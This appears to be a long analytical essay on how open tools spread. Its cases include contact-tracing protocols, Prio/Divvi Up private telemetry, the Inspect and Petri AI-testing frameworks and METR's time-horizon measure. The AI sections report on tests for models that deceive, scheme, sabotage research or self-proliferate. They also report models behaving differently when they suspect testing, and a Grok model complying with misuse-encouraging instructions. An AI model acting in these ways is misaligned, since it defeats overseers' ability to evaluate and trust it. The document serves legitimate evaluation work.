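A centralised app could not use the Apple-Google system, so it was subject to the phones' ordinary limits on Bluetooth. NDTV's *Apple, Google update coronavirus contact tracing tech ahead of launch* reported a rift between the companies and European governments over this. An app might have to stay open on the screen all day to keep detecting other phones, which would drain the battery and leave the phone unlocked in its owner's pocket. The limits existed because others had exploited constant background broadcasting, according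 to an article from The Verge reposted by IPS News. Germany switched to the Apple-Google system on 26 April, once it was clear the companies would not relax the limits.

The United Kingdom persisted with a centralised design for longer. NHSX, the health service's technology unit, built an app and tested it on the Isle of Wight in May. Lynskey and Veale told Parliament that two locked iPhones apparently could not detect each other unless a nearby Android phone woke them. The app could therefore miss an hour that two iPhone owners spent alone together.

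They also made a legal argument that closely resembles Pallas and colleagues' "obligation through implementation". The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. Lynskey and Veale suggested that the iPhone problem might have been acceptable if nobody knew how to avoid it, but decentralised systems without it were already widespread. Lawyers at Matrix Chambers advised that a centralised app would need much stronger justification than a decentralised one like DP-3T. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later testified that it is "difficult to criticise fast-moving technological developments where alternatives do not exist".

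On 18 June the government abandoned the centralised app. The health service cited its tests, in which the Apple-Google version worked better across different phones but estimated distance less reliably. University College London also credits pressure from Veale and others. DP-3T gave critics something specific to demand, but no regulator ordered the switch, and the app's trouble with iPhones would have been hard to tolerate even without legal objections.

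France kept its centralised app, StopCovid, which it launched in June. The app used ROBERT, a protocol by the French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC. In ROBERT, the server keeps a risk score for each user, and phones regularly check whether their user's score has passed the threshold. France faced the same GDPR and Bluetooth limits as Germany, so neither made a centralised app impossible. But France's app could not join the network that let decentralised apps exchange warnings across borders, which University College London says could serve up to 372 million people.

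By December 2020, at least 65 national and regional health authorities had released apps that used the decentralised approach.

### How many infections the apps prevented

The main estimate, which Wymant and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, covers England and Wales from the launch of the new app on 24 September 2020 to the end of that year. During that time the app sent about 1.7 million warnings. The researchers estimated its effect in two ways:

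- **A model** started from the number of warnings and the share of warned people who went on to test positive, and made assumptions about how far people reduced their contacts after a warning. It suggested that the app had prevented about 284,000 cases.
- **A statistical comparison** matched neighbouring local areas in which different shares of people used the app, and looked at how their case numbers diverged. It suggested about 594,000 cases and 8,700 deaths, against 32,500 deaths that actually occurred.

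The estimates are very uncertain. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* summarises them as 100,000 to 900,000 cases prevented and a 0.8% to 2.3% fall in infections for each extra 1% of uptake. Areas with many users may also have been more careful in other ways, which would inflate the estimate from comparing areas. Matching neighbouring areas reduces this bias but can't remove it. Still, both methods found a substantial benefit, and they have different weaknesses.

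Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app prevented at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths from March to July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux calculate that Switzerland's app, which about 22% of the population used at its peak, found about 1% of cases and that fewer than 2% of its warnings were useful, though it accounted for 5% of quarantines. The Swiss figures are not directly comparable with the British ones, because Vaudenay and Vuagnoux counted the infected people the app found, while Wymant and colleagues also counted the infections those people would have passed on.

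Bluetooth also measures distance poorly. In laboratory tests for the Swiss app, phones 1.5 metres apart registered as close contacts 57% of the time, and phones 3 metres apart did so 46% of the time. A centralised app that relied on Bluetooth would have had the same problem. But the decentralised apps' privacy made their benefits harder to measure, which led to work on private analytics, which add up figures from many phones without revealing any one person's.

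### Privacy without control

DP-3T removed the need to trust whoever ran the server, but users and governments still had to trust the companies that controlled the phones. Veale, who had helped design the protocol, argued in a 2020 essay that confidentiality alone does not protect people's rights, whether a government or a technology company is in charge. Sharon makes a related argument in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020). She accepts that Apple and Google had earned their advantage in making digital products, but not that it entitled them to influence health policy. She argues that the debate over privacy distracted people from this problem.

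Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, whose article calls the Swiss app a bad choice, also argue that the government's detailed rules departed from the spirit of the legal framework Parliament had passed for the app, in order to fit Apple and Google's terms. Google told a UK parliamentary committee in April 2020 that the two companies could disable the service region by region when it was no longer needed.

Defenders reply that the companies used this power to prevent surveillance. Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* argues that the design is robust against authoritarian governments. If Apple had opened background Bluetooth to Germany's health ministry, it would have struggled to refuse a government that wanted to track dissidents. Tina White, who ran the tracing project Covid Watch, told Morris that the announcement had slowed a push for a central database in the United States. Google also promised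 that the system would be voluntary, would not make money from advertising and would not outlast the pandemic. The companies shut the system down in September 2023.

The defence is persuasive about how Apple and Google behaved in this case, but it doesn't answer the objection that they got to decide. The companies denied Germany and the United Kingdom the access those governments wanted, just as they would have denied it to a dictatorship, and voters in neither country could overrule them. DP-3T's designers benefited because the companies agreed with them about central servers, but the companies' choices prevailed where the two sides disagreed, over access to Bluetooth and how much information apps should receive. Several of the designers have since called for governments to build up their own software teams, and for phones on which the operating system's maker doesn't have sole control over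 app delivery and updates.

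## Divvi Up and private measurement of software use

Health authorities could use Prio, a private analytics method, to measure how well the Covid apps worked without learning about individual users. ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, helped run the system, and that work grew into Divvi Up, the last of the five security and privacy cases.

Most software makers want to know how fast their programs run and how often something fails, so the programs send reports, known as telemetry, to the company's servers. Even a company that only wants totals ends up with a record for each user, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) gives an example from Firefox. If Mozilla knew that one website had become much slower overnight, its engineers could probably find the cause. But page speeds for individual sites would reveal people's browsing histories,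 so Firefox reported only overall averages.

In an older solution, each device changes some of its answers at random before sending them. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) explains that if devices rarely change their answers, the company usually receives the true ones, but if they change them often, the totals become unreliable. Suppose 1% of a million phones have a certain medical app, and each phone flips its answer 49% of the time. About a third of the time, the company would wrongly conclude that no phone had the app.

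### How two servers add up secret numbers

To take an example from Corrigan-Gibbs's *Privacy-preserving Firefox telemetry with Prio*, suppose Mozilla wants to know how many browsers have blocked a tracking cookie from Facebook. Each browser's answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Prio does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means that sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a prime of 101, for instance, 102 becomes 1. (Real systems use much larger primes.)

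1. **Split.** Alice's answer is 1. Her browser picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and sends it to server A. It sends server B the number that brings the sum to 1, which is 65, because 37 + 65 = 102.
2. **Add.** Each server adds up the shares it has received from all users.
3. **Combine.** The servers send their two sums to Mozilla, which adds them together.

| User | Answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
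|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Bob | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Carol | 1 | 14 | 88 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 2 | 30 | 73 |

Mozilla adds 30 and 73 to get 103, which wraps around to 2, the correct total. Server A's 37 reveals nothing about Alice's answer, because her browser would have been just as likely to pick 37 if her answer had been 0.

If the two servers' operators compared their shares, however, they could add 37 to 65 and recover Alice's answer. Two separate organisations must therefore run the servers, and at least one must be honest. They also need separate suppliers. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* that if both stored unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company could reconstruct the answers. Accuracy requires more trust than privacy does, because either operator can falsify the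 total on its own.

The total itself can reveal too much. If Alice is the only person in a batch, the total is her answer. Someone could also fill a batch with fake users whose answers they know, then subtract those answers from the total. To make this harder, the servers release nothing until a batch reaches a minimum size, and they can add random noise so that no one person's answer noticeably changes the result. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) notes that stronger protection makes the result less accurate.

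### How the servers reject false entries

Suppose Dan tries to inflate the count by sending shares that add up to 50 instead of 0 or 1. Each share looks random, so neither server could detect the fraud alone. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's main contribution was a fast way to detect such fraud.

The servers first choose a formula that separates permitted answers from forbidden ones. For a yes-or-no question, they can use x × (x − 1), which equals zero only if x is 0 or 1. Each user's device evaluates the formula on the user's answer. It encodes the first input to each multiplication in a polynomial, f, and the second input in another, g. A third polynomial, h, encodes the results and should equal f × g. The device sends the servers shares of a proof built from these polynomials.

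The servers then use their shares to check whether f × g equals h at a random point, and whether the formula gives the required result. If Dan's device sent a false result for a multiplication, f × g and h are different polynomials. Different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so a random check almost always detects the false result, and the servers discard the entry. The check requires the servers to exchange only a few hundred bytes, and it doesn't reveal the answer to either of them.

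The proof shows that an entry is allowed but not that it is true. If the servers accept times between 0 and 60 seconds, someone who took 30 seconds can still report 60, but not a million.

Prio was fast enough to be practical in Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's tests with five servers around the world. It processed entries 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy protection, while a comparable system that used conventional proofs was 267 times slower.

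### From a Stanford paper to Firefox

Mozilla first tried Prio in late 2018, in a test version of Firefox. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop new data privacy technique* reports that the trial ran beside Firefox's ordinary telemetry for six weeks and gathered more than 3 million values. Once engineers fixed one glitch, Prio's results matched the telemetry's exactly. But Mozilla ran both servers, so the trial tested Prio's arithmetic without giving users its privacy protection, which required a trustworthy outside party to run one of the servers.

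ISRG started processing data for the Covid apps in 2020. It had processed more than 12 billion measurements by December 2021, when it renamed the service Divvi Up.

Meanwhile, engineers from ISRG, Cloudflare and Mozilla had begun writing a standard for such systems, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). They started in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, and an IETF working group adopted the draft in March 2022. In DAP, a user's device encrypts each share so that only one server can read it, then sends both shares to a server called the Leader. The Leader forwards the share it can't read to a second server, the Helper.

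Grants paid for much of the development. According to Divvi Up's blog, the project received more than $1 million in 2022 from Google, the Ford Foundation and others, followed in April 2023 by funding from the Internet Society Foundation and Meta. In October 2023, Horizontal, a nonprofit that makes apps for human rights defenders, became the first organisation to use the finished service.

A week later ISRG announced the Firefox deployment. *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) describes how Divvi Up runs one server and Mozilla runs the other. The cloud company Fastly relays the reports, which hides users' internet addresses from both. Mozilla argued that Fastly and ISRG had staked their reputations on running these services honestly, so they would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla asked them to cheat.

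ISRG can't take much credit for persuading Mozilla. Mozilla tested Prio two years before ISRG offered a service, helped write DAP, and has an employee on ISRG's board. ISRG contributed by acting as the independent operator, a role Mozilla could not fill itself.

### The Firefox advertising trial

In July 2024, Mozilla released Firefox 128 with code for a more contentious use of DAP. Advertisers want to know how many people see an advertisement and later buy the product, and they usually find out by tracking people from site to site. Mozilla and Meta had designed an alternative called Privacy-Preserving Attribution (PPA). Firefox would record which advertisements a person had seen, and if that person later bought something, the seller's website could request a report from Firefox. Firefox would send the report to the two DAP servers in encrypted shares, and the seller would receive only a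 noisy total for many people.

Mozilla planned to test this only with advertisements for its own VPN on its site for web developers. But it turned the setting on by default without asking users first. In September 2024 the Austrian digital rights group noyb asked the country's data protection authority to investigate. In *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024), noyb accepts that PPA might be less invasive than cookies, but objects that Mozilla had not sought consent and that advertisers would probably use PPA in addition to their existing tracking.

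Privacy Guides' *"Privacy-Preserving" Attribution* (2024) argues that advertisers didn't need such an elaborate system because they could give each advertisement its own web address and count the visits. That works for people who click, but it misses those who see an advertisement and later visit the site another way, whom PPA was meant to count.

Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* (2024) argues that hiding IP addresses, combining reports and adding noise made the data anonymous under the GDPR. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that most people never change default settings and that asking for permission would only annoy them. He also thought that browser makers could not win an arms race against trackers, but that browsers and regulators could be harder on those who kept tracking people if advertisers had a harmless way to measure their results. heise online's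 *Firefox defends itself* criticizes him for not addressing whether Mozilla, which had just bought an advertising technology company, hoped to profit as a middleman.

Holley's argument is another version of the case for building first. Its weakness, which noyb identified, is that PPA did not require advertisers to give up cookies. The trial might have shown whether the system worked, but a test on Mozilla's own advertisements could not have shown whether other companies would stop tracking people.

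Mozilla never ran the trial. It told TechRadar that it had not activated the code or collected any data, and that it "should have done more to engage outside voices" (TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature* (2024)). Critics had good reason to think the trial was running, because Mozilla's help page had described PPA as "enabled". According to a later version of that page, Mozilla removed the feature because delays had made the experiment too late to inform the web standard it was meant for.

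Work on the standard has continued. Mozilla and Meta employees edited the W3C's draft, *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, published in April 2025. In February 2026, a Mozilla engineer proposed extensions to DAP to support the standard.

### Who uses Divvi Up now

ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) mentions Divvi Up's subscribers without giving a number, and quotes only one, Mozilla. Divvi Up's website names Mozilla and Horizontal, as well as Tinfoil, a website analytics service that runs its own modified copy of the software. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, July 2026) refers to Firefox "and other applications". The service itself therefore has two named users, the code has one more, and there may be others that ISRG hasn't named.

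Jones and Geoghegan count over 4.5 billion Divvi Up reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million in a week. The Covid apps produced 12 billion measurements in about a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one report can contain several measurements, but they don't suggest that Divvi Up has outgrown its first use.

Divvi Up does not seem to pay for itself. Charts in the annual report appear to show that it accounted for 19.2% of ISRG's spending in the first ten months of 2025, but only 9% of ISRG's income.

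The best argument that Divvi Up is merely early is its unfinished standard. In *Preparing for Our First Subscribers & New Funding*, Aas (2023) hoped to stay on the fifth draft of DAP for a long time, but the October 2026 draft was number 20. The working group had meant to submit the protocol for approval by December 2023, but it is still held up by a related document, among other things. Revisions have often changed the message format, which gives a cautious company a reason to wait. ACME, by comparison, became a standard little more than three years after Let's Encrypt opened.

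Even so, Divvi Up fits the definition of a stall better. Jones and Geoghegan list three barriers that kept similar earlier systems out of use: they were slow, they needed a cryptographer to set them up, and nobody could find an independent organisation to run the second server. Divvi Up has largely removed all three. A phone or browser can split a measurement in under a millisecond, ready-made settings cover common questions, and ISRG will run the second server. If those barriers had been the main problem, more companies should have signed up by now.

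### What an adopter gains

A website that uses Let's Encrypt gets the same encrypted connections as one that pays for a certificate, and it has no cheaper way to avoid the browser's warning. For a software maker, though, collecting raw data on its own server is cheaper than using Divvi Up. It would also learn more from the raw data, because its engineers could investigate one user's crash or use old records to answer a new question. With DAP, they have to choose the question in advance, and the servers can use each report only once.

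Divvi Up offers the most to an organisation that has already ruled out collecting the raw data. Mozilla's rules forbid collecting anything that could reveal which sites a person visits, so its only alternative to Divvi Up is to go without the data. Horizontal's users could be in danger if someone seized records about them. Other companies gain some protection against leaks and lawsuits, which may never happen, but they bear the extra cost either way. Their customers are also unlikely to notice the difference, because no browser puts a warning on an app that collects raw telemetry.

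A regulator could change this by deciding that raw collection is excessive now that a workable alternative exists, as Pallas and colleagues hoped. Browser makers could also change it for advertising by blocking tracking effectively. An advertiser that can still track people has little use for a noisy total, but if it couldn't track them, the total might be the only measurement it could get.

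## Inspect and other open tools for testing AI models

Inspect, the first of the three AI cases, had a better start than Divvi Up because anyone who tests AI models seriously needs something like it and would otherwise have to write it. Most software makers can manage without Divvi Up. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To run one, a tester must give a model many tasks and the tools to do them, contain what it does with those tools, grade the results and keep records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses Inspect for many of its own tests and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code for free.

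### One test, from dataset to log

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a secret piece of text, the flag, hidden on a computer system. Testers use these puzzles to see how well a model can hack. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation includes two tests of this kind. Combined and shortened, they look like this:

```
@task
def ctf():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("challenges.json"),
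        solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()], attempts=3),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

Suppose one challenge hides the flag `picoCTF{blue_door}` in a scrambled file. The test then runs like this:

1. Inspect takes the challenge from the dataset, which holds the instructions for the model, the files it needs and the correct flag.
2. Inspect sets up a sandbox and copies the files into it. Here the sandbox is a Docker container, an isolated environment that keeps the model's commands away from the rest of the tester's machine.
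3. The solver, `react`, runs the model in a loop. The model decides what to try, runs a command, reads the output and decides again. It might list the files, notice the scrambled one, write a short Python program to decode it and submit `picoCTF{blue_door}`. It gets up to three attempts, and the run stops at 30 messages.
4. The scorer, `includes`, marks the challenge as solved if the flag appears in the submitted answer.
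5. Inspect saves a log of the run, so the tester can check how the model got there.

Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, and a tester can switch to another company's model by changing one setting. The tester can also replace the solver with a ready-made coding agent such as Claude Code.

Because of this flexibility, two people can run the same challenges in Inspect and get different scores. A model will usually do better with three attempts than with one. Grading can vary too. Inspect can use a model to grade free-text answers, and in one of the documentation's examples the default grader is the model under test. Anyone who has the log can see how the model reached its answers, but readers who have only the published score can learn much less. Inspect also leaves the largest decisions to the tester, including which tests to run and what score would make a model too dangerous to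 release.

### A public institute with no power over labs

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. JJ Allaire, who had earlier worked on the popular open-source programs RStudio and Quarto, led Inspect's development. Allaire (2024) explained in *UK AI Safety Institute’s Inspect Testing Platform* that AISI made Inspect open to build trust and to let researchers, governments and labs work together. A public institute is well placed to do that because it doesn't sell a competing model, so a lab that helps improve its software isn't helping a rival.

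But AISI can't order a lab to do anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits it with more transparency than any voluntary regime, but points out that when a lab refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the government knew about AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Grok* that AISI works with leading developers and that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests.

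AISI therefore works with labs by invitation. That probably makes labs more willing to adopt its software, since they can do so without submitting to a regulator. It also gives AISI a reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose next model it hopes to see early.

### Outside testers gave up their own software

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive people or secretly pursue their own aims, already had a testing framework when Inspect came out and had run tens of thousands of samples on it. The group's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why it switched after a three-month trial.

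Apollo had been sceptical about switching to Inspect. Moving its existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs. Apollo would also lose control over design decisions, and it disagreed with some of Inspect's, such as how strictly the program checks data types. New features might also arrive more slowly from someone else's team. But Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes for agents, that Apollo would need months to build alone. Inspect's developers also impressed Apollo by often answering complex questions within hours and having many requested features ready the next morning.

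METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had put more work into its own platform, Vivaria, and so had more reason to keep it. Vivaria let a whole team work through one central server, while Inspect ran from the command line. In August 2024, METR's *Comparison with Inspect* listed several features that only Vivaria had. For example, a person could approve each of an agent's actions before it happened, or return to an earlier point in a run, change something and try again. Inspect had advantages too, including log files in a standard format that users could share with anyone. METR was already considering whether to turn Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect.

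METR now tells visitors to *Vivaria* that it is moving its own work to Inspect and winding down new development of Vivaria, and it recommends Inspect for new projects. In June 2026, AISI quoted a METR engineer who called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR contributes code to Inspect and has built its own open-source cloud platform on top of it.

AISI reports that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a user of Inspect Evals, a companion library of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* launched the library in November 2024 with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The library has since grown from dozens of tests to more than 200. Over roughly the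 same period, the number of code contributors to Inspect itself rose from over 50 to over 240.

This is level two of uptake, use of the code itself, and it is unusually clear that Inspect caused the change. Apollo and METR each already had working software and would presumably have kept it if Inspect had not existed. Inspect was also useful to its first adopter even if no one else used it, whereas DANE gave a website no benefit until browsers supported it. Inspect became more useful as others joined because they could exchange tests.

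In June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which covers sandboxes, access to models, computing and the other infrastructure around Inspect, with code where AISI can share it. AISI suggests that organisations use the playbook as a reference architecture for "building their own AISI".

### An older tool and a leaderboard

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open testing framework built by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, spread before Inspect did. It runs a model through academic benchmarks. In many of these tests, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. That works well for models anyone can download, but companies that offer a model only over the internet often don't reveal those probabilities. Inspect, by contrast, was designed to handle agents that use tools over many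 steps, which matter more for questions about hacking or escape from human control.

The harness owed much of its influence to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which used it to run a public leaderboard. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored about 49% on the harness's version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but about 64% on two other versions. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, while the others used only the letters A to D. Developers who wanted to rank well on the leaderboard therefore had to care about this seemingly minor programming choice.

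Independent programmers can affect what AI developers measure, at least when a gatekeeper uses their tool to publicly rank those developers. Inspect has no equivalent leaderboard that the leading labs must appear on.

### What the labs do with Inspect

Many web pages claim that the largest labs rely on Inspect. *inspect_ai*, an entry in an online guide to testing software, describes it as "used by Anthropic, DeepMind, and Google for safety evaluations". That line cites no evidence and treats DeepMind and Google as separate companies. "Used by" could also refer to several things a lab might do, which need different evidence.

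Allaire wrote in 2024 that frontier labs had contributed code to Inspect, though he didn't name them. This is weak evidence about how those labs test models before release, because a lab engineer may fix a bug in a free program for a side project or one small team.

Tests designed by labs are also available in Inspect. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* is a version of Google DeepMind's tests of self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Anyone can run it after some setup. But DeepMind could publish a test for Inspect, or let someone else convert it, and still use different software internally.

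xAI has made the clearest statement by a lab about its own tests. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that xAI used Inspect to measure the model's hacking ability on CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that academics collected from four existing competitions. The model card reports that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without hints. Inspect Evals had included CyBench since its launch, so xAI could have run it with very little work. This is consistent with the argument for building first.

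Even this doesn't show that Inspect affected a release decision. Grok 4 was already available to customers when xAI issued that version of the card. The card also gives no score at which xAI would have held the model back. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a CyBench score of 39% and no longer mentions Inspect. It reprints Grok 4's 43% for comparison, so xAI probably kept the same test set-up.

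The guide's claim is unsupported for Anthropic and Google. Some of their teams may well use Inspect, since it is free and good. But showing that the companies rely on it for release decisions would require a statement from them or a system card that names it.

Inspect also reaches labs indirectly, through outsiders who test their models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments that OpenAI and Meta have included in system cards, such as one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo found no evidence that this model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than other recent models. Apollo chose the software for the tests OpenAI let it run, and very probably used Inspect, since it builds all its new tests on it.

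### Petri travels from a lab to outsiders

Petri, the testing tool that Anthropic later handed to Meridian Labs, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers. It is built on Inspect, so a user can start an audit like any other Inspect test, but a language model does most of what a human tester would otherwise do.

To test whether a model will cover up fraud, for example, a tester writes a short description of the situation. An "auditor" model then invents the details, plays the other people involved, simulates the tools and keeps pressuring the model under test. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour. This lets testers try many situations with little effort, though the scores depend on how well the judge model works.

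Petri's first release had only 111 scenarios, and Anthropic called the results "very provisional". Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked as the lowest-risk of the leading models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic warned that the comparison was harder to make because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested. A competitor might also reasonably have doubted a ranking that Anthropic designed and ran and in which its model came first, so it made sense to move Petri to a neutral organization.

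Meridian was an obvious choice because Allaire, Inspect's creator, founded it, and it now develops Inspect with AISI. But the move doesn't give outsiders all of Anthropic's testing methods. According to *Petri*, a set of online notes about the tool, version 2.0 was a smaller public counterpart of Anthropic's internal audit. To compare Claude Mythos Preview with other companies' models, testers used 362 scenarios and averaged the scores of judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which reduces the risk of bias towards a judge's own maker.

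Outside groups have also modified Petri. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it normally would. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built an extension that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often than with Petri alone. According to Anthropic, Petri became a major part of how AISI tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later released its own add-on, Dish, which can make tests more realistic by running them with the instructions and surrounding software a model would have in real use.

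The most interesting adopter is xAI, because it competes with Anthropic. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an alignment audit that used an internal tool built from Petri 2.0 and xAI's own handwritten scenarios. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI had never published such an audit before, and it did so six months after Petri became freely available, which is decent evidence that the tool made a difference.

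xAI changed the tool and chose the scenarios, so its scores can't be compared directly with anyone else's. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) includes neither an automated audit nor CyBench.

| Model | Date of card | CyBench result | Names Inspect for CyBench | Reports an audit based on Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 39% | No | No |
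| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 53% | No | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | None listed | – | None listed |

xAI may still run both tests without publishing the results. It had also moved to other hacking tests, perhaps harder ones. But it could start and stop reporting results from the first two as it liked. Instagram dropped its encryption, which was also optional, about as easily.

### OpenAI's safeguard models and ROOST

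OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reached the public with a nonprofit's help, although it sorts online content rather than testing AI models. OpenAI released two versions in October 2025 that anyone can download. Most automatic moderation systems learn one set of rules during training, so a company has to retrain them when the rules change. McKay explains in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that these models instead read the rules each time and show their reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could give the model its written policy on cheating and a post to check against it.

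The nonprofit partner was Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), which McKay describes as a $27 million organisation that builds open safety software. OpenAI reports that ROOST helped identify what developers needed, test the model and write the documentation. On the day of the release, ROOST launched a community for people who use open models to protect online spaces. OpenAI commits in *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* to using the community's feedback in future versions. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) followed with ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

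ROOST may have made the models better and easier to use, but the basic approach was OpenAI's. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models for Online Harm Classification*, the release extended a system OpenAI already used internally. OpenAI was spreading its own method through a nonprofit, so this case offers almost no evidence that outsiders can change what a lab does.

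### Who chooses the tests

Inspect has set the practice of outside testers such as Apollo and METR. The evidence so far suggests that it has had less influence on the labs, which use it to run tests but choose the tests and decide what the results mean themselves. On CyBench, for instance, xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" and so did not add much risk. By that standard, a very dangerous model would pass if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one. No improvement to Inspect could fix this, because the problem is how xAI uses the score.

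Testing software can affect which tests a lab runs, because a lab is more likely to run one that takes an afternoon than one that takes a month. Outsiders sometimes supply the tests too. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) reports that Meta ran PropensityBench, a test from a collaboration led by the University of Maryland, before releasing Muse Spark. The test measures how a model behaves under simulated pressure at work. The academics influenced what Meta measured, but Meta decided whether to use their test and could ignore the result.

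An open test can also lose its value once a model has seen it, whereas the Signal Protocol stays secure even though everyone can read how it works. Meta (2026) found that awareness of being tested had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones whose materials were public. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. The solutions to the DeepMind tests in Inspect Evals are encrypted to keep them out of future training data. Builders can publish the software and keep the most sensitive tasks private, but then other people can't fully check what a score measures, and allowing such checks was one of the main reasons for making the tools open.

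## METR's capability tests and its template for scaling policies

Testers who use Inspect still have to decide which tests to run and what score should stop a release. METR, the nonprofit that replaced its own platform, Vivaria, with Inspect, has tried to help with both decisions. It tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, and in 2023 it published a template for policies that tie the results of such tests to safeguards or a halt.

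This case comes closest of the eight to the plan Paul Christiano described in 2021, in which outsiders would advise labs on whether to deploy a model. METR began as ARC Evals, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and METR credits him with much of the template's content and design.

### How the time horizon works

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. This is easier to interpret than a score such as 43% on a set of hacking puzzles, which means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the puzzles are. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate, though the model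 itself may work much faster.

Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of each of six lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks the model completes | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 of 20 | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 13 of 20 | 65% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 7 of 20 | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% | 20% |

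METR fits a curve to results like these. In the formula, t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

```
success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

For this model, the best fit is roughly h = 2 hours and β = 1, so its 50% horizon is two hours. METR (2026) also gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate, p:

```
horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
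```

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, which gives a horizon of 30 minutes. The gap is usually wider for real models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent models whose 80% horizons were roughly a quarter to a tenth as long as their 50% horizons. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated that it had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute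 tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Running out of tasks

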